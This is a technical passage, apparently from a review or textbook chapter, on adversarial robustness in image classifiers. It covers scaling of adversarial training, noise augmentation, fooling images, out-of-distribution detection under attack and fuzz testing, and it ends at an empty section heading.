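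Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to convert loss into accuracy: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. For their largest network in these runs and 100 million of their best images, the three terms of the loss are 0.061, 0.109 and 0.561, which gives a robust accuracy of about 71%. Doubling the number of images would add about 1.2 percentage points and doubling the size of the network about 0.7, and either change would double the computation.

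The same arithmetic gives a ceiling on accuracy. As the network and the image set grow without limit, only the third term remains. That term is 0.48 with perfect images, or about 90% accuracy, and 0.561 with the best generator in the study, or about 84%. The team also fitted a different formula to more of its runs. That formula's floor for perfect images is 0.52, or about 87% accuracy on the straight line, so the ceiling is uncertain by at least a few points.

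The formula also implied that Wang's network, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. So Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights on more images, and it reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their best network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. Its robust accuracy was 73.71%, usually rounded to 74%.

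They estimated that matching human accuracy on attacked images would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, even with an unlimited supply of perfect images. That is several hundred million times what their best network needed, and would take 25,000 H100 processors about 3,000 years. The estimate extrapolates far beyond any run they made and covers only one training method, one family of networks and one dataset. It is strong evidence against simply enlarging the current method, but it might not apply to a better training method.

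### Images that fool people too

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classified the attacked versions, and the three people also classified the originals.

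If people would get the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, which is close to the formula's ceiling. The claim that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their labels comes from this figure. But people also made mistakes on the originals, where their average accuracy was about 25 points higher than on the attacked versions. That difference is about 660 images, so the attack caused errors on nearly 7% of the test set. The rest of the tenth are images that people found hard even without the attack.

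A second count gives a similar figure. The team called an image valid if at least two of the four classifiers labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, and some of the pictures show a recognisable animal of the wrong kind. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

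The sample was only three colleagues, who knew the purpose of the study, and the pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels. Still, the study found a real fault in the benchmark. A limit of 8/255 per pixel is supposed to guarantee that the true class stays the same, but for some of these images it doesn't. This fault explains only part of the shortfall, because 1,902 of the 2,629 images that the network got wrong were still valid by the team's own rule.

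### The best results so far

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the results of 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. These were the highest robust accuracies in his tables of July 2026:

| Dataset | Limit per pixel | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% |

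The attacker could change the ImageNet images only half as much, so the ImageNet figure isn't comparable with the other two. All three models are less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary networks. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

All three records use MeanSparse, which Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues introduced in *MeanSparse* (2024). After adversarial training, the method adds a step before each of the network's activation functions (the function that replaces negative sums with zero, or a smoother equivalent). The developer computes the mean and standard deviation of each channel, a group of related values inside the network, over the training set. The added step then blocks variation within a chosen number of standard deviations of the mean and lets larger deviations through. If an attack relies on many small shifts inside the network, this step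 removes some of them.

On CIFAR-10, the method gains only 1.6 points over Bartoldson's network, which has the same basic design. The blocking also complicates the measurement, because a value that doesn't respond to small changes has no slope for an attack to follow. An attack built around the added step could therefore lower the 75.28% by more than 1.6 points.

### Whether large ordinary training sets are enough

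All these results combine more images with adversarial training, which multiplies the computation. A very large ordinary training set would be a much simpler defence if it made a network robust on its own. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered test images by changing colours, overlaying geometric patterns, adding objects and simulating effects such as blur. They also used artistic renderings of the same kinds of object. Their measure was the attack success rate, the share of images that a model classified correctly before the change but incorrectly after it.

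A tenfold increase in training data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 points lower. But models trained on more data also tend to be larger. When the team separated the two factors, a tenfold increase in data accounted for only 0.46 points of the reduction, and a tenfold increase in model size for 12.5. The selection of the images also seems to matter. Attacks succeeded 10.3% of the time against the best model, DINOv2-G, which was trained on 142 million curated images. That rate was slightly lower than for models trained on about 155 times as many images. These estimates are rough because they come from 36 models that differ in many other ways.

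More importantly, none of these attacks used the model's gradients to search for a harmful change. The study therefore shows how well large models handle unusual pictures. Zimmerli and colleagues leave open whether the trends hold against gradient-based attacks. Schmidt and colleagues had earlier used such attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Ordinary training usually gave the best clean accuracy, but training against the largest perturbations gave the best robust accuracy for almost every size of attack. At the dataset sizes they tested, extra data supplemented adversarial training but did not replace it. Their largest dataset had about 600,000 images, so the result could differ with billions.

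## Training with random noise added to real inputs

Noise augmentation adds fresh random noise to every image in the batch before each weight update, and training is otherwise unchanged. The noise is usually either uniform, with every change in a range such as −8/255 to 8/255 equally likely, or Gaussian, with a standard deviation σ that sets the typical size of a change. Developers normally stop adding noise after training, but one defence, covered later, continues to add it when classifying new images and takes a vote over the predictions for many noisy copies.

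The objective has the same form as that of adversarial training, but averages over random changes instead of searching for the worst one:

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> [ E<sub>δ ∼ *P*</sub> *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here *P* is the noise distribution. One random draw per image is enough to estimate the inner average, so an epoch takes about as long as an ordinary one. If the noise stays within the attacker's perturbation set *S*, the average loss cannot exceed the highest one:

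E<sub>δ ∼ *P*</sub> *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ≤ max<sub>δ ∈ *S*</sub> *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)

Training can therefore bring the left side close to zero while the right side stays large. The difference can be very large when the input has thousands of values.

### Why random changes cancel out

Consider a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, the number of brightness values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Every weight is +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts "stop sign" when its score is positive. An attacker who can move each input by 8/255 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. If each direction is random, most of the changes cancel, and the standard deviation of the shift in score is only √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.7.

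Suppose a photograph of a stop sign has a score of 20. Raising or lowering each input at random would change the prediction only if it shifted the score by more than 11 standard deviations, and the chance of that is below 1 in 10<sup>28</sup>. An attacker can change the prediction by moving every input by 1.7/255, about a fifth of the allowed amount. The attacker's advantage over noise is a factor of √*n* for *n* inputs, so it grows with the size of the image.

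The same numbers show why training on noise doesn't fix this weakness. With the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−score)), the loss on the clean photograph is about 0.000000002. Noise raises the average loss to only about 0.000000009, so gradient descent makes almost no change to the model, even though the worst permitted change to the photograph raises the loss to 76. Drawing more noise would hardly help, because even the most harmful of 20 random patterns lowers the score by only about 3.2 on average.

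Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument when they introduced FGSM, and added that noise often makes an image easier to classify. In their control experiment on MNIST, a network trained with noise that moved each pixel up or down by the full limit misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, and one trained with uniform noise misclassified 90.4%. Neither did much better than a network with no defence (89.4%), and both did far worse than one with adversarial training (17.9%).

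### Noise and attacks measured on the same networks

The most systematic comparison is PRBench, in which Zhang and colleagues tested 229 networks on seven datasets. Besides clean and robust accuracy, they measured probabilistic robustness, the probability that a network still classifies an image correctly after a random change. For an image *x* with label *y* and noise of radius γ, it is

PR(*x*, γ) = P<sub>δ</sub>[ *f*(*x* + δ) = *y* ]

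They estimated it from 100 random changes per image and averaged it only over images the network classified correctly before noise was added. These are their results for a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10. The training noise and the training attack both had a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | PR, noise radius 0.03 | PR, noise radius 0.12 | Seconds per epoch |
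|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 3 |
| Highest losses among 20 random changes | 89.91% | 0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 30 |

Noise training barely lowers clean accuracy and takes no extra time, but it gives no protection against AutoAttack. The third method draws 20 random changes for each image and concentrates on the most damaging ones. It takes twice as long as PGD training, and its network also fails completely under AutoAttack. That network's accuracy was 33.45% under 20-step PGD, so a developer who had tested it only with PGD would have thought it partly robust.

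PGD training also has the higher PR at both radii, which led Zhang and colleagues to suggest that there may be little practical need for methods aimed at random noise. But they left out misclassified images when calculating PR, so that a network would get no credit for staying wrong under noise. This favours PGD training, because the PGD-trained network misclassifies 10% more of the images before any noise is added, and PR doesn't count those errors.

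Multiplying PR by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that a network classifies correctly both before and after noise is added. At radius 0.03, this share is 93% for noise training and 84% for PGD training. At 0.12, four times the training radius, it is 66% for noise training and 80% for PGD training. However, the largest network in the benchmark, a pretrained vision transformer, reaches 89% at 0.12 with noise training, 87% with ordinary training and 86% with PGD training. Adversarial training is therefore a poor choice for a developer who expects mild camera noise and no attacker.

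### Errors in noise and the distance to an adversarial example

Although noise training fails against strong attacks, errors under noise do say something about how close adversarial examples are. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from the linear case, where a formula connects the two exactly. If a classifier gets a share μ of an image's noisy copies wrong under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

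*d* = −σ Φ<sup>−1</sup>(μ)

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup>(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction μ of the area to its left. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate μ of 1%, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(μ) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, 24 times as far. A change of size 0.23, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, alters each by about 1/255. A modest error rate in visible noise therefore implies that an invisible change can also fool the classifier.

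Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula by experiment. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. Training on noise and adversarial training both increased the noise a network could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training increased the tolerable noise more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula, as its errors were further away than the formula predicted from its performance in noise.

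For any classifier, linear or not, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if the error rate μ is below one half, at least half of an image's noisy copies lie within −σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(μ) of an error. This result bounds distances from the noisy copies, so only the experiments support the link for clean images.

The formula shows that noise training would have to reach an extremely low error rate to remove adversarial examples. For a linear classifier with equally large weights to withstand changes of up to 8/255 to every value, its nearest error must be more than 1.74 from the input. With σ = 0.1, that requires an error rate in noise of about 10<sup>−67</sup>. Random sampling could never find errors that rare, so training on random samples could not correct them. Real networks have far higher error rates in noise. One that Ford and colleagues trained on noise with σ = 0.15 classified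 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

Noise is more useful as a quick check on a proposed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But a defence that works can also fail this check. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially resists small attacks, but it classified only 78.2% of images correctly in heavy Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network appears to round each pixel towards black or white, which makes it far from linear.

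### The claim that noise could replace adversarial training

Small gains from noise encouraged researchers to combine it with other inexpensive changes to training. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, began by asking what adversarial training does to a network's class scores, also called logits. Write *z<sub>y</sub>* for the score of the correct class and *z<sub>k</sub>* for that of another class. If the scores change in a straight line, the smallest change per pixel that can make the other class win is

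ε = (*z<sub>y</sub>* − *z<sub>k</sub>*) / ‖∇<sub>*x*</sub>*z<sub>y</sub>* − ∇<sub>*x*</sub>*z<sub>k</sub>*‖<sub>1</sub>

The numerator is the lead of the correct class, and the denominator measures how quickly an attacker can reduce that lead. Adversarial training reduced the lead, but it reduced the denominator much more. Shafahi and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce the effect by shrinking the scores directly, without attacks in the training loop.

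Label smoothing discourages confident predictions by setting the target probability for the correct class below 100%. With ten classes and the strongest setting tested, the target was 14.5% for the correct class and 9.5% for each of the others. Logit squeezing keeps the original labels and adds a penalty for large scores.

On MNIST, with perturbations limited to 0.3 of the pixel range, a network trained with Gaussian noise alone kept about 11% accuracy under 40-step PGD, and one trained with label smoothing alone kept 0%. Combining the two gave about 77%, compared with 93% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with noise and logit squeezing seemed to do better than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. It had 92.68% clean accuracy and 52.55% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.25% and 45.84%.

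Shafahi and colleagues then ran a longer attack on a similar network, whose accuracy fell from 52.30% under 20 steps to 40.94% under 1,000. They acknowledged that the network was less robust than the adversarially trained one in this test, but recommended the method for its speed, its clean accuracy and its results against weaker attackers.

Tests by Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, suggest that even 40.94% may be far too high. They had already trained networks with Gaussian noise and logit squeezing, following an earlier version of the recipe. They attacked these networks first with standard PGD settings, then with larger steps, more steps and many random starting points (10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10). The perturbation limits were 0.3 of the pixel range on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

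| Dataset and training | Accuracy under standard PGD | Accuracy under the strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise with logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noise with logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 6.7% |

On CIFAR-10, results from the standard attack put the two methods in the wrong order. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that logit squeezing had created many separate peaks. An attack that climbs from one starting point can get stuck on a low peak and miss a harmful change elsewhere within the limit. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to a harmful change.

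Label smoothing can also make a network seem more robust than it is. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with strong label smoothing and no noise. Its accuracy was 74.83% under 20-step PGD, but 6.86% under one of the attacks in AutoAttack and 0.15% under an attack with more carefully chosen starting points. An adversarially trained network scored between 49% and 52% in all three tests.

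Neither team attacked the networks that Shafahi and colleagues had trained, and the label-smoothing test left out the noise, so the evidence against the claim is indirect. It is still strong, because each ingredient lost nearly all its apparent robustness under a better search. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) likewise found that restraining the scores is not enough on its own to resist strong attacks, though it can improve a network that also gets adversarial training.

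### Blur, fog and other natural damage

Random noise is a more natural choice where the threat is a bad camera or bad weather. The standard tests are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2018. They apply 15 main kinds of damage to the test images, such as blur, snow and compression, each at five levels of severity. Ford and colleagues measured these accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five levels:

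| Damage | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds tested | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise (grain from low light) | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

The two defences have almost the same overall average accuracy, but noise training helps most when the image damage resembles the noise used in training. Both defences greatly reduce accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images. At the most severe level of contrast loss, accuracy was 86% with ordinary training, 55% with adversarial training and 19% with noise training. One plausible reason is that low contrast shrinks the differences between pixels, and both defences teach a network to ignore small differences. Training with stronger noise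 (σ up to 0.4) lowered the overall average to 74.7%, below that of ordinary training.

The gains from noise training can also depend on details that a person would hardly notice. On ImageNet-C, it raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6% when Ford and colleagues corrupted the images in memory, but only from 38.8% to 42.7% on the published JPEG files. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network's accuracy was 57% in memory and 10% on the JPEGs, because compression had slightly altered the noise that the network had learned to handle.

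Developers can vary the training images in other random ways. Flips, small shifts and crops are routine, and the networks above were trained with them. A more drastic method, Stylized ImageNet, repaints the training photographs in the styles of different paintings, so that surface texture no longer indicates the class. Ford and colleagues report that it moderately improves performance on every kind of damage, at least on the compressed files. Training on a broad variety of changes therefore seems to avoid some of the losses that come with training on a single kind of noise.

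### Noise shaped like an attack

In the linear example, noise fails because almost all of it points in directions that do not affect the score. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tried to put more of the noise in directions that do. They trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale images of clothing, and recorded how the values in one of its inner layers changed when they attacked the images. They then added Gaussian noise with the same covariance to that layer, so values that shifted together under attack also shifted together in the noise. They froze the earlier layers and retrained the later ones on clean images.

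Against AutoPGD, an attack that adjusts its own step size, accuracy was 33% with this structured noise, 4% with independent noise of the same overall strength, and 0% with no noise. The attack was limited to 0.16 of the pixel range. Finding the structure did not require the attack, because measuring how the layer responded to images with Gaussian noise worked about as well.

The same method helped with natural damage to images when the noise matched the damage. Training with noise whose structure was taken from motion blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 30% to 64%, and noise whose structure was taken from rotation raised accuracy on rotated images from 28% to 63%. But noise matched to one kind of damage rarely helped with another, and stronger noise lowered accuracy on clean images.

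Adversarial training still protected better against attacks. At a limit of 0.1, it kept 74% accuracy under PGD, compared with 57% for training with structured noise. Preble and colleagues present their method as a proof of concept. They tested it mainly on one small network, with a shorter trial on a vision transformer.

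## Training on wholly random inputs

A classifier with a fixed list of classes has to choose one even for pure static, which belongs to none of them. The network converts its scores *z* into class probabilities with the softmax function,

*p<sub>k</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>k</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*)

and these always add up to 100%, whatever the input. The highest of them is the network's confidence. With ten classes it can be as low as 10%, when all the probabilities are equal. If networks gave nonsense a confidence near 10%, a developer could set a threshold and send every input below it to a person. Ordinary networks often give nonsense a very high confidence instead.

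### Fooling images

Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, and counted an error whenever the network gave one digit more than half the probability. This happened for 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A CIFAR-10 network made the same error on 93.4% of noise images, and labelled about half of those "frog". An attacker who wanted a different class could take one gradient step from a random noise image. This worked on 75% of attempts on average, and the hardest class, airplane, took about four tries.

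Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for such images without using gradients. Their program altered images at random and kept any change that raised the network's confidence in some class. On MNIST, it took fewer than 50 rounds to produce unrecognisable images that the network classified as each of the ten digits with 99.99% confidence. The program did less well on ImageNet, where images that looked like static reached a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although those for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%. A second version, which drew regular patterns, reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

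Some of these patterns contained a recognisable feature, such as the red stitching on a white background in the "baseball". Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a network trained to separate classes needs to learn only the features that distinguish them, and can assign each class a far larger region of the input space than its real examples occupy.

### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that high confidence is unavoidable for a large family of networks. ReLU replaces negative sums with zero. As explained earlier, each pattern of zeros reduces the network to one linear formula, so the input space divides into a finite number of regions with one formula each.

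Take almost any input *x* and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it along a straight line away from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so the moving input can't leave a region and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the input must eventually stay in one. From then on, the score of class *k* is

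*z<sub>k</sub>* = α (*v<sub>k</sub>* · *x*) + *a<sub>k</sub>*

where *v<sub>k</sub>* and *a<sub>k</sub>* no longer change. The class with the largest *v<sub>k</sub>* · *x* pulls ahead, and its lead grows in proportion to α. With two classes and a lead of 0.5α, the confidence is 73% at α = 2, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical *v<sub>k</sub>* in a region, which is almost certain in a trained network.

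Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up uniform noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 on MNIST and 8.1 on CIFAR-10. When they clipped the images back to the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

Radial basis function (RBF) networks avoid the problem. They compute scores from the distance between the input and stored examples, so their class probabilities even out when the input is far from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues measured a 0% error rate on noise for one such network, but it generalised poorly to ordinary images, and they found deeper versions hard to train.

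### A "none of these" class

The most obvious remedy is to add a class for nonsense images. Nguyen and colleagues put 6,000 fooling images into MNIST as an eleventh class, retrained the network, and evolved new images to fool it. They repeated this until they had 15 networks and the extra class made up a quarter of the training set. They could still evolve unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

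On ImageNet, retraining the network with an added class of 9,000 fooling images lowered its median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But part of the gain came from recognising the drawing method. The retrained network also assigned the new class to 45 of 70 pictures that people had bred with the same method to look like real objects. An attacker who drew nonsense images by another method might therefore fool the network more easily.

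### Asking for even probabilities

A developer can also keep the original classes and train the network to be unsure. The loss gets a second term for inputs *z* that belong to none of the *K* classes:

E<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) + λ E<sub>*z*</sub> [ −(1/*K*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> log *p<sub>k</sub>*(*z*) ]

The new term is smallest when every class has probability 1/*K*. With ten classes, this minimum is 2.30, compared with 4.15 when one class has probability 0.91 and the others have 0.01 each. λ sets the weight of this term.

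Hein and colleagues used a close variant that penalises the highest probability. Half of each training batch was noise, made from random pixels or from training images with their pixels shuffled, then blurred and restored to full contrast. They also trained a version called ACET, in which an attack first alters each noise image to raise the network's confidence. These are the average confidences of their CIFAR-10 networks:

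| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Noise altered by an attack | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

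Training on noise removed the classifier's false confidence on noise and left its error rate on ordinary test images at 8.87%. It also reduced false confidence on images of house numbers, but made no real difference on CIFAR-100 or images of classrooms, whose structure is closer to that of the training photographs. This is a serious limitation, because a car camera is much more likely to record an unfamiliar object than pure static.

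### Unrelated photographs instead of noise

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich replaced the noise with a large, varied collection of real images that belong to none of the classes. For CIFAR-10, they used photographs from the web, after removing any also in the CIFAR datasets, and tested the network on kinds of image it had not trained on.

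The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a lower confidence than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. Outlier exposure raised AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 64.9% to 92.2% on a smaller version of ImageNet. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network also had to reject 34.9% of the familiar ones, compared with 9.5% after outlier exposure. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, using Wikipedia sentences as the outliers raised AUROC from 82.7% to 97.7%.

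Hendrycks and colleagues also tried using training images with added noise as outliers. The network quickly memorised the pattern of the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. In another comparison on CIFAR-10, outliers from an image generator raised the score from 88.1% to 89.6%, while real photographs raised it to 97.2%.

The variety of the outlier images mattered more than their number. Training with 50,000 web photographs worked almost as well as training with far more, whereas a CIFAR-100 network gained hardly anything from using the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as outliers. Outlier exposure also improved classifiers with a rejection class, but they still did worse than networks trained to assign equal probability to every class when given an outlier.

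More recent results show the same gap between detecting noise and detecting realistic images. In *VOLTA* (2026), a CIFAR-100 classifier scored 90% at detecting uniform noise, but a classifier trained on half of the classes in the small ImageNet set scored 57% at detecting the other half. A good score on noise is therefore weak evidence that a network will detect an unfamiliar object.

### When an attacker adjusts the nonsense

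The noise-trained network in the table had 10.0% confidence on plain noise but 98.5% after an attack altered the noise. The attack could move each pixel by 0.3 of its range, and the result still looked like noise. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen this earlier on MNIST, where training cut the error rate on Gaussian noise to zero but one gradient step could still fool the network. Random samples rarely include the changes an attacker would choose, which is also why noise augmentation fails on real images.

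ACET applies adversarial training to the noise. For each noise image *z*, it looks for the nearby image *u* with the highest confidence and trains the network to lower it:

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) + λ E<sub>*z*</sub> [ max<sub>‖*u* − *z*‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε</sub> log max<sub>*k*</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>*(*u*) ]

Here ‖*u* − *z*‖<sub>∞</sub> is the largest change to any pixel. Training used 40 PGD steps, and the network's confidence stayed at 11.2% under a 200-step attack. The training did not protect the network against ordinary adversarial examples. Its average confidence on them fell to 63.3%, but the AUROC for telling them from unaltered images was 51%, about the same as guessing.

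Outlier exposure also fails under attack. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) let an attacker change each pixel of an unfamiliar image by up to 0.01 of its range. The score of a CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure for detecting house numbers fell from 97.6% to 3.7%, which means the network was nearly always more confident on the altered house numbers than on CIFAR-10 images. A version of ACET trained on web photographs still scored 88.0%.

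That 88.0% may be too high, because a network trained to give even probabilities can have a constant output around an unfamiliar image. The gradient there is zero, so an attack that follows it can't move. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, added more starting points and an attack that needs no gradients. They retrained ACET with different outlier photographs, and it scored 4.6% on the same task. ATOM, a similar method that concentrates on difficult outliers, scored 24.1%. The change of training data doesn't explain the low scores, since they report that the original developers' networks did even worse.

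An attacker may also want the classifier to reject a real stop sign. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) showed in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* that small changes to familiar images can mislead detectors too. They trained on attacked images, both familiar and unfamiliar, and reported a 58.4% improvement in AUROC on CIFAR-10. The same team later developed ATOM, so this improvement needs checking against stronger attacks. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests more widely, averaging its results over five attacks and a test without any.

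### Proved limits on confidence

Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced the attack with a calculated upper limit on the confidence that any attack could produce. They used interval bound propagation, which calculates lower and upper limits for every number in the network, layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3, and each can change by up to 0.01. Its highest value is 2 × 0.51 − 0.29 = 0.73 and its lowest is 2 × 0.49 − 0.31 = 0.67. The next layer starts from that range, and the last layer gives the limit on confidence. As with the approach that Kolter's team took, this limit can be too high, because the calculation lets every value reach its extreme independently.

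Their method, GOOD, trains the network to lower this limit around outlier photographs. It worked very well on house numbers, where the network had 96.3% clean accuracy and a guaranteed score of 98.1% at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs with changes of up to 0.03 of the pixel range. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3, the score for detecting letters was 99.0% when they were unaltered, but the guaranteed score was only 3.3%. On CIFAR-10, some of the outlier photographs showed CIFAR-10 classes, so forcing low confidence around all of them also lowered it on familiar images. The score for detecting unaltered CIFAR-100 images fell to 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for ordinary training.

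Meinke and colleagues got around this by training a small second network to estimate *q*(*x*), the probability that an input is familiar. They combined it with an ordinary classifier's probabilities *c<sub>k</sub>*(*x*):

*p<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) *c<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) + (1 − *q*(*x*)) / *K*

Since *c<sub>k</sub>* can't exceed 1, limiting *q* is enough to limit the confidence. With ten classes, if *q* is at most 0.2 everywhere in the perturbation set, the confidence is at most 0.2 + 0.8/10, or 28%, however badly the attack fools the classifier. The second network's final weights are all negative, so its estimate of familiarity falls as its internal values grow. This also removes the high confidence far from the data that Hein and colleagues proved for ordinary ReLU networks.

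The combined model had 94.99% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.01% for ordinary training. It scored 98.3% at detecting unaltered house numbers and was guaranteed to score at least 53.3% under changes of up to 0.01. That guarantee is far better than the near-zero scores of undefended networks, but too low to rely on. Meinke and colleagues acknowledged that no method at the time could guarantee a useful false positive rate at a fixed threshold. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) later used a form of randomized smoothing to obtain guarantees for any network design without extra training.

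### Fuzz testing a network

Testers fuzz an ordinary program to find crashes, but a network doesn't crash when it misclassifies an image, so they need another sign of failure. DeepXplore, which Kexin Pei and three co-authors introduced in 2017, runs several networks built for the same task and uses gradients to find inputs for which their outputs differ. It also tries to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. TensorFuzz, which Augustus Odena and Ian Goodfellow introduced in 2018, alters inputs at random and keeps those that produce new patterns of activity inside the network. It found numerical errors, and inputs for which a network and a lower-precision copy of it gave different outputs.

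These tools find real failures, which developers can add to the training data. But activating every neuron is a weak standard. A few tests might activate all 1,000 neurons of a small network at least once, while there are up to 2<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, possible combinations of active and inactive neurons.

The input space is larger still. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can be set 256 ways, so there are 256<sup>3072</sup>, or about 10<sup>7398</sup>, possible images. A tester who tried a million random images a second for a century would test about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup>, fewer than one in every 10<sup>7382</sup> possible images.

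Random tests can still estimate how often a network fails on random images. If 3,000 independent tests find no failure, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But the estimate applies only to images drawn the same way, and uniform noise almost never looks like a photograph. The chance that a random image falls within 8/255 of a particular photograph at every pixel value is at most (17/256)<sup>3072</sup>, or about 10<sup>−3618</sup>. Testing or training on pure noise therefore practically never includes the slightly altered stop sign an attacker would use.

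## Turning random noise into a proof

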